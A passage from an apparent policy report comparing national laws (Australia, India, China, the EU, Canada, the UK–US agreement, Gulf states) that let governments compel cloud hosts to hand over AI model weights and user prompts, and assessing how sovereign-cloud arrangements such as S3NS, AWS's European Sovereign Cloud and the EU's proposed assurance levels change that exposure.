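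Every compulsory notice must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, and must serve national security or the investigation of an offence that carries at least three years in prison. A notice does not need a judge's approval, but a company that objects to a capability notice can have it assessed by a technical expert and a retired judge. Agencies still need a warrant for anything that would have required one before 2018, so a notice cannot replace the warrant needed to obtain a customer's prompts.

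The law forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness", including a new ability to break a form of encryption. A weakness that officials introduce only into a particular target's technology does not count as systemic. Officials could therefore order a host to weaken the protection of a single customer's account, provided this did not put other customers at risk. In a shared cloud, it is hard to weaken one customer's protection without endangering others, which gives hosts their best ground for objecting.

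Revealing a notice without permission can lead to five years in prison. A company can avoid a penalty for refusing to do something in another country if doing it would break that country's law, a defence the British Act lacks in this form. An American host could rely on it where the Stored Communications Act forbids disclosure. In the law's first years, the Australian government's annual reports recorded dozens of voluntary requests from police and no capability notices. Those reports leave out the domestic intelligence agency, so they don't show that the power is unused.

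### India

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government or a state government order the interception, monitoring or decryption of "any information" held in "any computer resource". This wording would cover weights, prompts and keys. The grounds include defence, state security, public order and the investigation of any offence, a much lower threshold than Australia's. Anyone who fails to help can go to prison for up to seven years.

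A senior civil servant, normally the home secretary of the central or state government, issues the order. A committee of other officials reviews it afterwards, and no judge is involved. An order lasts up to 60 days, and the government can extend it to 180. The company must keep it confidential.

The 2009 rules under the Act limit decryption to information that the company itself encrypted or for which it controls the key. They do not otherwise require hosts to redesign their systems. The limit does not protect the many customers who let the host manage their keys. Section 69's reach outside India is less clear. An American host could argue that the section does not cover files in Singapore, but if the government disagreed, the host's employees in Hyderabad would face prosecution.

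### China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. It sets no evidence threshold and does not require an independent judge to approve requests. The Counterterrorism Law requires telecoms and internet companies to give the security services technical interfaces and help with decryption. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, police and state security bodies that need data must follow "strict" approval procedures, but these are internal to the state.

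The duty to cooperate in China's 2017 National Intelligence Law has no territorial limit in its text. Some lawyers read it as a general statement of principle, and the law also says that intelligence work must respect people's rights. For a customer in Frankfurt who rents machines from Alibaba Cloud, this debate matters less than who can open the files. If engineers in Hangzhou had access, they would have little chance of refusing an official request, and a German court could not protect them if they did refuse.

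The Data Security Law also works as a blocking statute. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' approval. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) in serious cases and can lose their business licence. A separate law applies the same rule to personal information. Both laws go further than the two European rules discussed earlier because they require approval in every case, with no exceptions that a company can assess for itself.

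American hosts have partly avoided the conflict between US and Chinese law by having Chinese companies operate their cloud services in China. Chinese companies run the AWS regions in Beijing and Ningxia, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's cloud there. If the American company really cannot open the files, it has a good argument that it lacks control of them under US law and so need not produce them for American authorities. The arrangement also puts the data more firmly within reach of Chinese orders.

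### The European Union

The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one EU country send an order directly to a provider's designated office in another, wherever the provider stores the data. A German court investigating a fraud could send an order to an American host's office in Luxembourg for files in Virginia. The regulation covers every provider that offers services in the EU, including cloud storage providers, and applies in all member states except Denmark.

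The safeguards depend on the type of data, much as in the United States. A prosecutor can order subscriber details for any offence. For content and most traffic data, a judge must issue or approve the order. The offence must also normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, although some crimes, such as online fraud, qualify regardless. Every order must be necessary and proportionate. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and can face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses.

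For content, the issuing authority generally has to notify the country where the provider has its office, and that country then has ten days to object. Salgado recommends this as a model for reforming the CLOUD Act. The regulation also requires authorities to approach the company that controls the data before its cloud host, unless they cannot identify that company or contacting it could harm the investigation. The Justice Department gives its prosecutors similar advice, but the European rule is binding.

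An order can require secrecy for as long as telling the suspect would endanger the case. It cannot require the host to change its systems or decrypt anything. Content includes any digital data that is not subscriber or traffic data, so it would cover a customer's stored weights. But as with an American warrant, the court would need a criminal case in which the weights were evidence.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation can put American hosts in conflict with US law, just as the CLOUD Act can put them in conflict with European law. For example, US law may forbid a host to disclose a German suspect's prompts. If the host objects to the order on that ground, a court in the country that issued it weighs the two countries' interests. If the court upholds the order, the host must either defy it or break US law. The EU's rules cover only criminal cases, but each member state also has its own intelligence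 laws and can search data centres on its territory under its own criminal procedure.

### Canada and the OVHcloud order

A Canadian judge can order a company to produce data if there are reasonable grounds to believe the data will provide evidence of an offence. The data must be in the company's possession or control, and police have argued that this can include data abroad. In April 2024, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained such an order against OVHcloud, a French host with data centres in Quebec and Ontario. The police wanted subscriber and account details linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia.

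French law bars companies from giving technical or commercial documents to a foreign investigation unless an international agreement allows it. The French authorities told OVHcloud that Canada should use the two countries' legal assistance treaty. In September 2025, a judge of the Ontario Court of Justice nevertheless refused to cancel the order. She relied largely on OVHcloud's business in Canada, which gave it a "virtual presence" there. OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision.

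The case closely resembles Microsoft's dispute over the emails in Dublin, except that the host is European and the investigators are not American. European customers often choose OVHcloud because it has a French parent. D-Central's *Canada AI Cloud Residency Index*, a vendor's comparison of 22 providers, rates OVHcloud's exposure to the CLOUD Act as "low" but notes that the Ontario order arose independently of that Act. A French host can therefore offer reasonable protection against American orders but little against orders from other countries where it does business. However, the Ontario order did not seek content, and a court might look harder at one that did.

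Canada is also close to adopting a capability law. Bill C-22, introduced in March 2026, would require "core providers" to maintain the technical ability to comply with warrants and production orders. The public safety minister could impose further requirements on individual companies through secret orders, which the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, would have to approve. The Government of Canada (2026) stresses that this part of the bill gives police and intelligence officers no new power to obtain information. That is correct, but it is also true of a British capability notice.

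Bill C-22 defines an electronic service provider broadly, as Fasken (2026) notes, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawful Access Act, 2026 (Bill C-22) including authority governance measures* lists cloud computing and storage among the activities covered. One of the bill's more controversial powers would let police demand, without a warrant, that a company confirm whether it serves a particular person. Mondaq's *Bill C‑22* explains that this power applies only to telecommunications companies, so it would not cover cloud hosts.

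Before the House of Commons passed the bill in June, its public safety committee made several changes, which Geist (2026), in *Midnight Madness*, describes:

- Ministerial orders can last no more than two years.
- The government can make companies keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to six months instead of a year.
- A company need not comply with an order that would create a systemic vulnerability, though a flaw that exposes only the target's data does not count as one.
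- A company need not decrypt a user's data unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* describes the last rule as a bar on compelled decryption without mentioning the exception. The exception is important to cloud customers because hosts encrypt stored files by default with keys they manage themselves, so they would have to decrypt those files if a warrant required it. Global News also reports that an independent review agency would have to examine each ministerial order within 30 days.

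The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that Apple, Google and other companies warned that Canada's Bill C-22 could weaken encryption, and that some threatened to withdraw services from the country if it passed unchanged. A constitutional lawyer quoted in Western Standard's *Justice Centre warns Bill C-22 threatens Canadians’ online privacy* objected that officials could inspect business premises without a warrant. On 25 November, a Senate committee finished amending the bill. Head Topics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards* reports that one amendment would recognise the security risks of weakening encryption, and another would have the minister consult technical experts before making regulations. The full Senate still had to vote, and the House could reject the changes.

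### Executive agreements

The CLOUD Act creates an exception to the American blocking statutes for countries that have an executive agreement with the United States. These countries can send orders directly to American providers, which may then comply without breaking US law. Any obligation to comply must come from the other country's own law, because the agreement itself does not impose one.

To approve an agreement, the Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, must certify to Congress that the country's laws protect privacy and civil liberties well enough. Congress then has 180 days to block it. The foreign orders must also meet several conditions:

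- They must concern serious crime, including terrorism.
- They must identify a specific person, account or device, and have a reasonable justification based on credible facts.
- A judge or another independent authority must be able to review them.
- They may not intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States, or be used to suppress free speech.

The British agreement came into force in October 2022, and the only other one so far, with Australia, came into force in January 2024. According to the Justice Department's November 2024 report to Congress, Britain sent American providers 20,142 requests in roughly the first two years. More than 99% were for interception, which Britain often could not get through a treaty request. American authorities sent 63 requests to British providers in the same period.

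That is about 320 British requests for every American one. British suspects mostly use American services, while American investigators can usually get what they want from those companies under domestic law, so the ratio does not mean that Britain is more intrusive. Salgado found that companies' own reports also showed heavy British use. Australian use was much lighter by mid-2025, and he thought the Australian agreement might not yet be fully operational.

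Canada has been negotiating an agreement since 2022, and talks were still under way in July 2026, when US Senator Wyden wrote to the administration about Bill C-22 (Wyden, 2026). The EU started talks in 2019 and resumed them in 2023 after a long pause. An agreement with the EU would remove much of the conflict between the e-Evidence Regulation and American law, but it would be harder to negotiate than the British one because the United States would have to be satisfied with the criminal justice systems of more than two dozen countries.

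The agreements cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data, but they do not stop Britain from imposing that requirement under its own law. Salgado warned that Britain could combine the two. If a capability notice made Apple's backups readable, Britain could then use the agreement to obtain them. He wants Congress to amend the CLOUD Act so that the Attorney General considers a country's capability mandates when deciding whether it qualifies for an agreement. The amended Act could also require the other country to let American companies tell the Justice Department about its surveillance demands. This would be sensible for AI hosts too, because a secret notice about one customer's data could affect the security of every model they store.

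### Whether an agreement could carry a demand for weights

The British agreement covers the contents of communications and "computer data stored or processed for a user". Weights that a developer keeps in rented storage easily fit the second category, perhaps more easily than they fit the Stored Communications Act. The agreement applies to a company only when it acts as a provider, so it probably doesn't cover weights that AWS or Google holds for its own catalogue.

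Britain could not use the agreement to get GPT or Claude from an American host, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and the ban on targeting Americans includes corporations. In principle, Britain could request the stored weights of a French or Korean developer, but only if it was investigating a serious crime and had reason to believe the weights were relevant. The most plausible case would be an investigation into a stolen model. The agreement was not designed for obtaining another country's technology, and these conditions make it poorly suited to that.

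A British agency that wanted an American model would do better to serve a domestic warrant on a host with a copy in London than to use the agreement, because the ban on targeting Americans applies only to orders under the agreement and not to everything Britain does on its own territory. Wyden makes a similar point about data. His staff asked British officials whether their law or the agreement ruled out certain kinds of espionage against the United States, and received no assurance that they did. In one of his scenarios, a government orders an American company to store a target's backups locally, then sends officers into the data centre to seize them. Another involves the keys that companies use to sign software updates. A government that obtained a host's signing keys might be able to install altered software on the machines that run a model, then copy the model's weights from memory.

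### American models in Gulf data centres

The Gulf states are the hardest test of this risk because American companies are putting very large AI installations there, and these countries have neither CLOUD Act agreements nor independent courts like Britain's. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati technology company with close ties to the ruling family, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain is planning data centres with American partners including xAI and AWS.

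If OpenAI serves its best models from Abu Dhabi, their weights will be in a building that an Emirati company owns and where Emirati police have authority.

The UAE could demand model weights and users' conversations through a local order. Its free zones have their own commercial laws, and some have their own courts, but federal criminal law applies in all of them. The UAE's federal privacy law exempts data held by security and judicial authorities. The American operator could object that US law forbids it to disclose users' conversations. That objection would not cover weights that count as the operator's own property, and G42 could raise it only if it were subject to the same US law.

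Officials could also put pressure on employees. Salgado lists harassment and arrests among the methods governments have used against American companies. In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice president, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not supplied messages in a drug case. WhatsApp said it could not read them, and a judge ordered his release the next day. Dzodan had no access to the messages. Threatening an engineer in Abu Dhabi who could export a weight file would be much more useful, especially if the engineer's residence permit depended on the job.

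Physical seizure is the crudest method and probably the least likely. Officials who took the machines would get encrypted disks and lose the contents of memory when the power went off (the section on encryption examines how well this protection holds). The United States would also notice immediately and could stop chip exports, software updates and technical support, all of which the UAE has spent years trying to secure. A government that wanted to keep the partnership would find a secret copy more attractive. A terabyte file takes only minutes to copy, so the main safeguard is ensuring that nobody on site can export it in readable form.

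The assurances that governments have published are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power away from China. When the two countries announced the campus, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres. In November 2025, it authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. These commitments include no public promise that the UAE will not order a host to hand over weights or prompts.

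Microsoft and G42 went somewhat further in 2024 with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft has described commitments on security, export controls and responsible AI, but a developer or customer would need to read the agreement to know whether it restricts Emirati orders for access to models or data.

Other Gulf states have tried to address the issue through legislation. A 2018 Bahraini law allows a foreign cloud customer's data to remain under the jurisdiction of the customer's home country, even when it is stored in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would create "data embassies", where data centres could operate under another country's law. Such rules are better than a general promise of partnership because a host can cite them in court. But the state can change them, and its courts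 would interpret them. A developer unwilling to rely on such rules should keep its most valuable weights elsewhere, or make sure that the local operator never has a readable copy.

### The regimes compared

The table omits the Gulf states because their published laws and assurances do not clearly answer most of these questions. "Data abroad" refers to the authority each country claims in law over data stored abroad, which is often more than it can enforce.

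| Regime | Who issues the order | Test | Independent review | Secrecy | Changes to systems | Data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Usually a minister; police chiefs for some equipment warrants | Necessary and proportionate for a listed purpose | Judicial Commissioner, normally beforehand | Recipient may not reveal a notice | Yes, including removal of the company's own encryption | Yes, though Apple is challenging this |
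| Australian 2018 law | Agency head, or Attorney-General for new capabilities | Reasonable, proportionate, practicable and feasible | None beforehand for notices; warrant still needed for content | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Yes, but no systemic weakness | Yes, with a defence if foreign law forbids compliance |
| Chinese intelligence and security laws | Security and intelligence bodies | Broad state security or criminal purposes | None outside the state | Duty to protect intelligence secrets | Yes, technical interfaces and decryption help | No stated limit on the duty to cooperate |
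| Indian section 69 | Senior civil servant | Necessary or expedient for security, public order or any criminal investigation | Committee of officials, afterwards | Company must keep the order confidential | Decryption only where the company controls the key or applied the encryption | Unclear |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judge for content; prosecutor for subscriber details | Necessary and proportionate; usually a three-year offence for content | Judge beforehand for content; notified country can often object | Can delay notice to the suspect | No | Yes |
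| Canadian production order | Judge or justice | Reasonable grounds to believe the data is evidence | Judge or justice beforehand | Court can impose a gag order | No | Yes, according to the Ontario court in the OVHcloud case |
| Canadian Bill C-22 (not yet law in late November 2026) | Public safety minister, for individual capability orders | Needed to support existing access powers | Intelligence Commissioner beforehand; review agency within 30 days | Company generally may not reveal an order | Yes, but no systemic vulnerability | Depends on the warrant or production order it supports |

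## What sovereign-cloud arrangements change

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service set up so that some or all of it comes under the authority of one country or bloc. Sellers use the term loosely. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* notes that AWS, Microsoft and Google all market sovereign services in Europe, where their rivals sell sovereign clouds as a way to avoid AWS, Microsoft and Google. To find out what a product does about compelled access, a buyer has to ask about several things separately:

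- **Storage:** where the disks are.
- **Staff:** who can log in to the machines, and from which country.
- **Keys:** who can decrypt the files.
- **Software updates:** who writes new code and who installs it.
- **Operating company:** which company runs the service.
- **Owners:** who can give that company instructions.

Police in the country where the disks are located can enter the building, but access to a file depends on who the staff are and who holds the encryption keys. A court deciding whom it can order to produce that file looks at the company operating the cloud and at that company's owners.

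A company that writes a cloud's software could use an update to add a way into the data, even if it stores none of that data itself. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order under the All Writs Act of 1789 that would have made Apple write software to help unlock a suspect's phone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. An American company that supplies software to a foreign cloud could face a similar demand, and it is unclear whether the courts would uphold it.

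The table leaves out keys, because customers can often arrange those separately.

| Arrangement | Example | Storage | Staff | Who writes the software | Who owns the operating company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional data boundary | Microsoft's EU boundary | EU | Microsoft's, not all in the EU | Microsoft | American shareholders, through Microsoft |
| Separate region run by a local subsidiary | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Germany | AWS's, in the EU | AWS | Amazon |
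| US technology run by a locally controlled company | S3NS, Bleu | France | The French company's | Google or Microsoft | French companies; Google has a minority stake in S3NS |
| Locally owned provider | STACKIT | Germany and Austria | STACKIT's | STACKIT and its suppliers | The German Schwarz Group |
| Isolated installation | Google Distributed Cloud for the German armed forces | Customer's own site | Customer's | Google | The German state |

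### Services owned by an American company

A regional data boundary is a promise about where data goes. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives about Microsoft's. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) names them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, Lagarde said that since January 2025 Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European customers' data does not leave the EU.

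Carniaux, the Microsoft executive mentioned earlier, could not guarantee under oath that French data was safe from the US authorities. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data." He had no commercial reason to exaggerate this risk to a parliament whose government is his customer, so the statement is strong evidence of how Microsoft understands its legal duties.

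The admission does not show that Microsoft has ever handed over such data. Carniaux also said that the company demands a precise justification for each request, tries to redirect it to the customer, and had not seen a European company affected in recent years. That last claim is weaker than the admission because it covers companies rather than individuals, and Microsoft could not have told the senators about a secret order under section 702.

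Even with a data boundary, American authorities can order Microsoft to produce a file much as they could before. French authorities can also order Microsoft's French company to produce it, and can search any data centre in France.

AWS goes further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. ITPro describes it as separate from other AWS regions and says customers' data is stored only there. German subsidiaries run it, and their managers and staff live in the EU.

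An American court would address its order to Amazon. Under the control test described earlier, Amazon almost certainly controls the data its wholly owned subsidiary holds. But if nobody at the parent company can log in to the German machines, Amazon would have to tell the subsidiary's directors to retrieve the data. Directors of a German limited company must normally follow their shareholder's instructions unless those instructions are unlawful. They could argue that European data law makes this one unlawful.

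Amazon could then tell the American judge that it had tried to comply and failed. This might help show good faith, but a judge could reply that Amazon designed the structure and can replace the directors. The separate region probably makes an American order slower to carry out and harder to keep secret, since people in Germany would have to know about it, but it does not put the data out of reach.

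The German government has received similar advice. Its interior ministry asked legal scholars at the University of Cologne whether American agencies can get data from clouds outside the United States. The scholars concluded that the Stored Communications Act and section 702 let American authorities compel providers to hand over data even from European data centres, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. Their opinion, which datenrecht.ch dates to March 2025, became public through a freedom of information request.

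The opinion is an academic reading of foreign law and does not bind any court. It also does not show how often the agencies use these powers against European customers. But the ministry was not selling a cloud service, and the opinion matches what Microsoft conceded three months later.

### American technology under local control

S3NS and Bleu are French companies that run American cloud software. The defence and technology company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software. The telecoms company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's. S3NS and Bleu run the machines, employ the staff and install the updates themselves.

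If an American prosecutor served Google with a warrant for an S3NS customer's files, Google could answer that it does not have them and has no right to demand them. As a minority shareholder in S3NS, Google could make this argument much more easily than Amazon could about its own subsidiary. French authorities can still use their usual powers to order S3NS to produce the files.

Prosecutors could turn to the French parent companies instead. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026), by a US Chamber of Commerce vice president, lists European companies that the American government trusts with sensitive contracts. One is Thales, which supplies electronic passport covers and identity systems to the Department of Homeland Security. Heiber offers this as a reason for Europe to trust American companies in return, but the example also shows that Thales does enough business in the United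 States to care what American officials and judges think.

Doing business in the United States, however, does not by itself give an American court power over every Thales company. The prosecutor would need jurisdiction over a company that controls the S3NS data, and the American subsidiary that makes passport covers has no access to that data.

Updates are the other weak point. S3NS and Bleu can inspect new code before they install it, but a large cloud platform contains too much code for anyone to check every line, so a backdoor could go unnoticed. Adding one would be a serious step for Google or Microsoft, and there is no public sign that the US government has demanded it. Losing access to updates seems more likely. If the US government barred Google from supporting S3NS, the machines would keep running but would gradually become less secure.

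For customers who want American cloud software, this is probably the largest reduction in American access they can get from a change of operator.

### Local owners and isolated installations

STACKIT is German-owned and runs its own cloud in Germany and Austria. Its parent, the Schwarz Group, also owns the supermarket chain Lidl, which has stores in the United States, so an American court has jurisdiction over at least one company in the group. This should matter little to STACKIT's customers, because Lidl's subsidiary in Virginia can neither open their files nor instruct STACKIT to do so.

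A host's commercial ties abroad can matter more than its local ownership. The Canadian order against OVHcloud showed that a European host that runs its own data centres and sells cloud services abroad can receive orders from the countries where it does business. Customers should therefore ask where the host does cloud business, as well as where its owners live.

The owners of a domestic provider can also sell it to a foreign company. In November 2025 the American IT company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch company that hosts systems behind DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for government services. The data would have stayed in the same Dutch buildings with the same staff, but an American parent company could have given those staff instructions. The Dutch government blocked the purchase.

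Most customers cannot count on a government to do this. A contract can give them the right to leave if the host is sold, but moving a large system may take longer than the sale.

BWI, the state-owned company that runs IT for the German armed forces, agreed in 2025 to use an isolated installation of Google's cloud. A US order to Google would not produce anything German soldiers had typed, because Google doesn't hold that data. The German government is the customer, so it can get the data without an order.

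The United States can still restrict the sale of chips, new software and technical support. An isolated installation should keep working for a while after such a restriction, but a service that runs on the supplier's own machines can stop the same day.

### How much foreign computing American companies operate

Many governments have tried to gain control over computing by getting companies to build data centres at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how often foreign companies run them. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries and reviewed the sources by hand. Their search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total.

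For each project, they recorded who ran the data centre or provided cloud services in it. They weighted the results by investment, as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
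| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of these projects, but they run the expensive ones. Excluding projects with no known operator raises the American share of investment to about 75%. Richardson and colleagues also combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76% as the share of the world's capacity over which the US government might claim jurisdiction.

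The 76% figure is much less certain than it looks, and Richardson and colleagues seem right to call it an initial estimate. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, some of the data centres may never open, and public information about Chinese projects is poor. The search question also mentioned "partnerships with large companies", which may have favoured well-publicised American deals.

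Jurisdiction over an operator also does not guarantee access to customers' data. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines, so an order to Equinix would rarely produce a tenant's files. The study is good evidence that local data centers often have foreign operators, but it cannot show how many of those operators could read what their customers store.

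### French ownership limits

Some governments now treat exposure to foreign orders as a reason to exclude a provider from public contracts. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does this through a certificate called SecNumCloud. Since 2022, the certificate has required a provider to have its head office in the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. They also may not have a veto or choose most of the directors.

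These limits follow the logic of the American control test fairly closely. The American lawyers cited earlier on control thought a 25% stake could be enough for a court to find control, and SecNumCloud's cap is just below that.

AWS and Microsoft cannot meet the ownership limits with services they own, but a French company that runs their software can. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025. A 2024 French law requires central government bodies to protect especially sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by non-EU authorities, which makes the certificate almost a requirement for that work. Private companies can still choose a provider without it.

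### The EU's proposed four levels

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules to address dependence on non-EU cloud providers. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes them as an attempt to scale up ideas that France and others had already tried. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) estimates that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

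The proposal would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and require public bodies to buy at the level that suits the work. The criteria come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The expected shares of government data for levels 1 to 3 come from *Cloud*, an article in the German trade magazine digital-magazin.de, and the level 4 share is the remainder.

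| Level | Can an American-owned provider qualify? | Staff | American software | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, through an EU company | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Allowed | 70% |
| 2 | Yes, if it shows that it prevents foreign access and disruption | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | Allowed, with audits and a plan for replacing it | 20% |
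| 3 | Only if the Commission approves the United States | EU citizens in the EU | Allowed, with audits and a plan for replacing it | 9% |
| 4 | No | EU citizens in the EU | Only if no foreign company effectively controls its development | 1% |

Level 1 offers almost no protection against American orders to hand over data. The provider must keep customers' data in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise, but it doesn't have to prevent a foreign government from obtaining that data. The provider can also assess its own compliance, while higher levels require an independent audit.

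One condition at level 1 excludes foreign-owned providers whose home country requires them to report software flaws to its authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers but not American ones.

For AWS and Microsoft, the wording matters most at Level 2. An American-owned provider would have to demonstrate legal, technical and organisational measures ensuring that "access by a third country" to customer data "is prevented". Amazon cannot prevent access by contract, because a promise to a European customer does not cancel an American warrant. A strict auditor would accept only a service whose American owner could not open the files, while a lenient one might accept a separate region with European staff.

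The same level requires measures to prevent the foreign owner from making the provider enforce foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions are also legitimate under European law. That is also hard for an American-owned company to promise.

At level 3 the proposal normally excludes foreign-controlled providers, but Article 18 lets the Commission make exceptions for whole countries. (The annex refers to Article 19 here, apparently by mistake.) A country must meet six conditions, including these four. The EU must have decided that the country protects personal data adequately, and its markets must be open to European providers. It must also have no powers over providers that conflict with the Data Act's rules on foreign access, and no measures to make a provider disrupt its service.

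The United States has an adequacy decision for companies that join a data privacy scheme, but it would struggle to meet the other conditions. Section 702 is hard to reconcile with the Data Act, and the government's June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that it can make a company cut off foreign customers within hours. On a plain reading, Article 18 excludes the United States from level 3. But the Commission would decide by implementing act, with national representatives voting on the draft, so trade negotiations could influence the result.

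S3NS and Bleu might reach level 3, depending on how auditors treat their American suppliers, because that level allows support only from companies without foreign control. Level 4 would be much harder because Google and Microsoft decide how the software develops. The criteria don't cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on American chips.

### Where the proposal stands

The proposal can become law only if both Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council agree, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). On 11 November 2026, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the two members leading Parliament's work on the proposal, presented a draft report. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that they want to keep the four levels but fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty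 washing". Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

Solier and van Lanschot would replace separate national decisions about which level of cloud each activity needs with one common list. They would also include private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that this would cover only a company's critical activities. For example, a power company might need a level 3 cloud to control its grid but have no required level for its payroll.

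Change would be slow even after the law was adopted. Governments would have a year from its entry into force to assess their risks, then up to 12 months to move a service that failed the assessment. An exception, which could be important for the most capable AI models, would also let a public body depart from the rules if no recognised service met its needs and no reasonable alternative existed.

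Some supporters of European providers think the proposal is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. The Commission's estimates support this. If 70% of government data needs only level 1, most public bodies could stay with their American host and gain little protection from American orders.

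### The American objections

The US government opposes the EU proposal. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*, which cites Reuters. He named SecNumCloud and the EU proposal as threats to American companies, and pointed to a debate in Malaysia as a sign that the concern was spreading. The diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments.

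Rubio wanted them to stress that CLOUD Act requests are subject to Justice Department oversight, judicial review and legal safeguards, and that the law should not be "conflated with China's data access rules". This is a largely fair description of the CLOUD Act and of how it differs from the Chinese laws.

But a European government choosing a cloud host has to consider every American power over that host, including section 702 and export controls, which a defence of the CLOUD Act does not address. Rubio's cable was also his fourth instruction to staff to oppose foreign efforts to regulate, criticise or replace American technology companies. The researcher Mathilde Velliet warned that such campaigns could strengthen Europeans' impression that those companies are close to the Trump administration.

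Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, accepts that Europe may want security and control, but objects to excluding a company because of its nationality alone. His examples include Leonardo DRS, an Italian-owned company that is the only developer of key parts for American missile submarines.

The comparison does not fully support Heiber's case. The United States normally requires foreign-owned companies that do classified work to shield that work from their parent companies, often by putting American citizens in charge. This requirement resembles the level 2 safeguards. Levels 3 and 4, which look at ownership first, are stricter, so Heiber's complaint about them is reasonable, but the Commission expects them to cover only about a tenth of government data.

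The Commission says the framework is non-discriminatory because providers from partner countries can qualify if they meet the conditions. Many of the affected companies disagree, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that most of the critics are from outside the EU.

The cost is also disputed. A think tank put it at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the research. Up to €80 billion of the total would fall on private companies, depending largely on whether the EU extends the rules to them. The cost for public bodies alone would be much smaller, although the think tank is right to count the high cost of rewriting software for a new host.

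Lawfare's *Two Visions of Digital Sovereignty* argued in 2023 that demanding "immunity to non-EU law" would make European data less safe and cut it off from leading providers. It argued instead for agreements between countries that respect the rule of law. Such an agreement would work well for criminal evidence, but the EU and the United States have yet to conclude one, and it would not cover intelligence collection or a decision to withdraw a model.

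### What this does for closed weights

Most of these arrangements aim to protect a customer's data. A closed model's weights raise a different problem because the customer does not own them and the developer normally keeps its own copy.

In September 2025, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology, would host the service. If neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can see the prompts, a US order to either company should not produce a German civil servant's conversations. US prosecutors would have to seek them from SAP, which has a large American business, or ask the German government for help.

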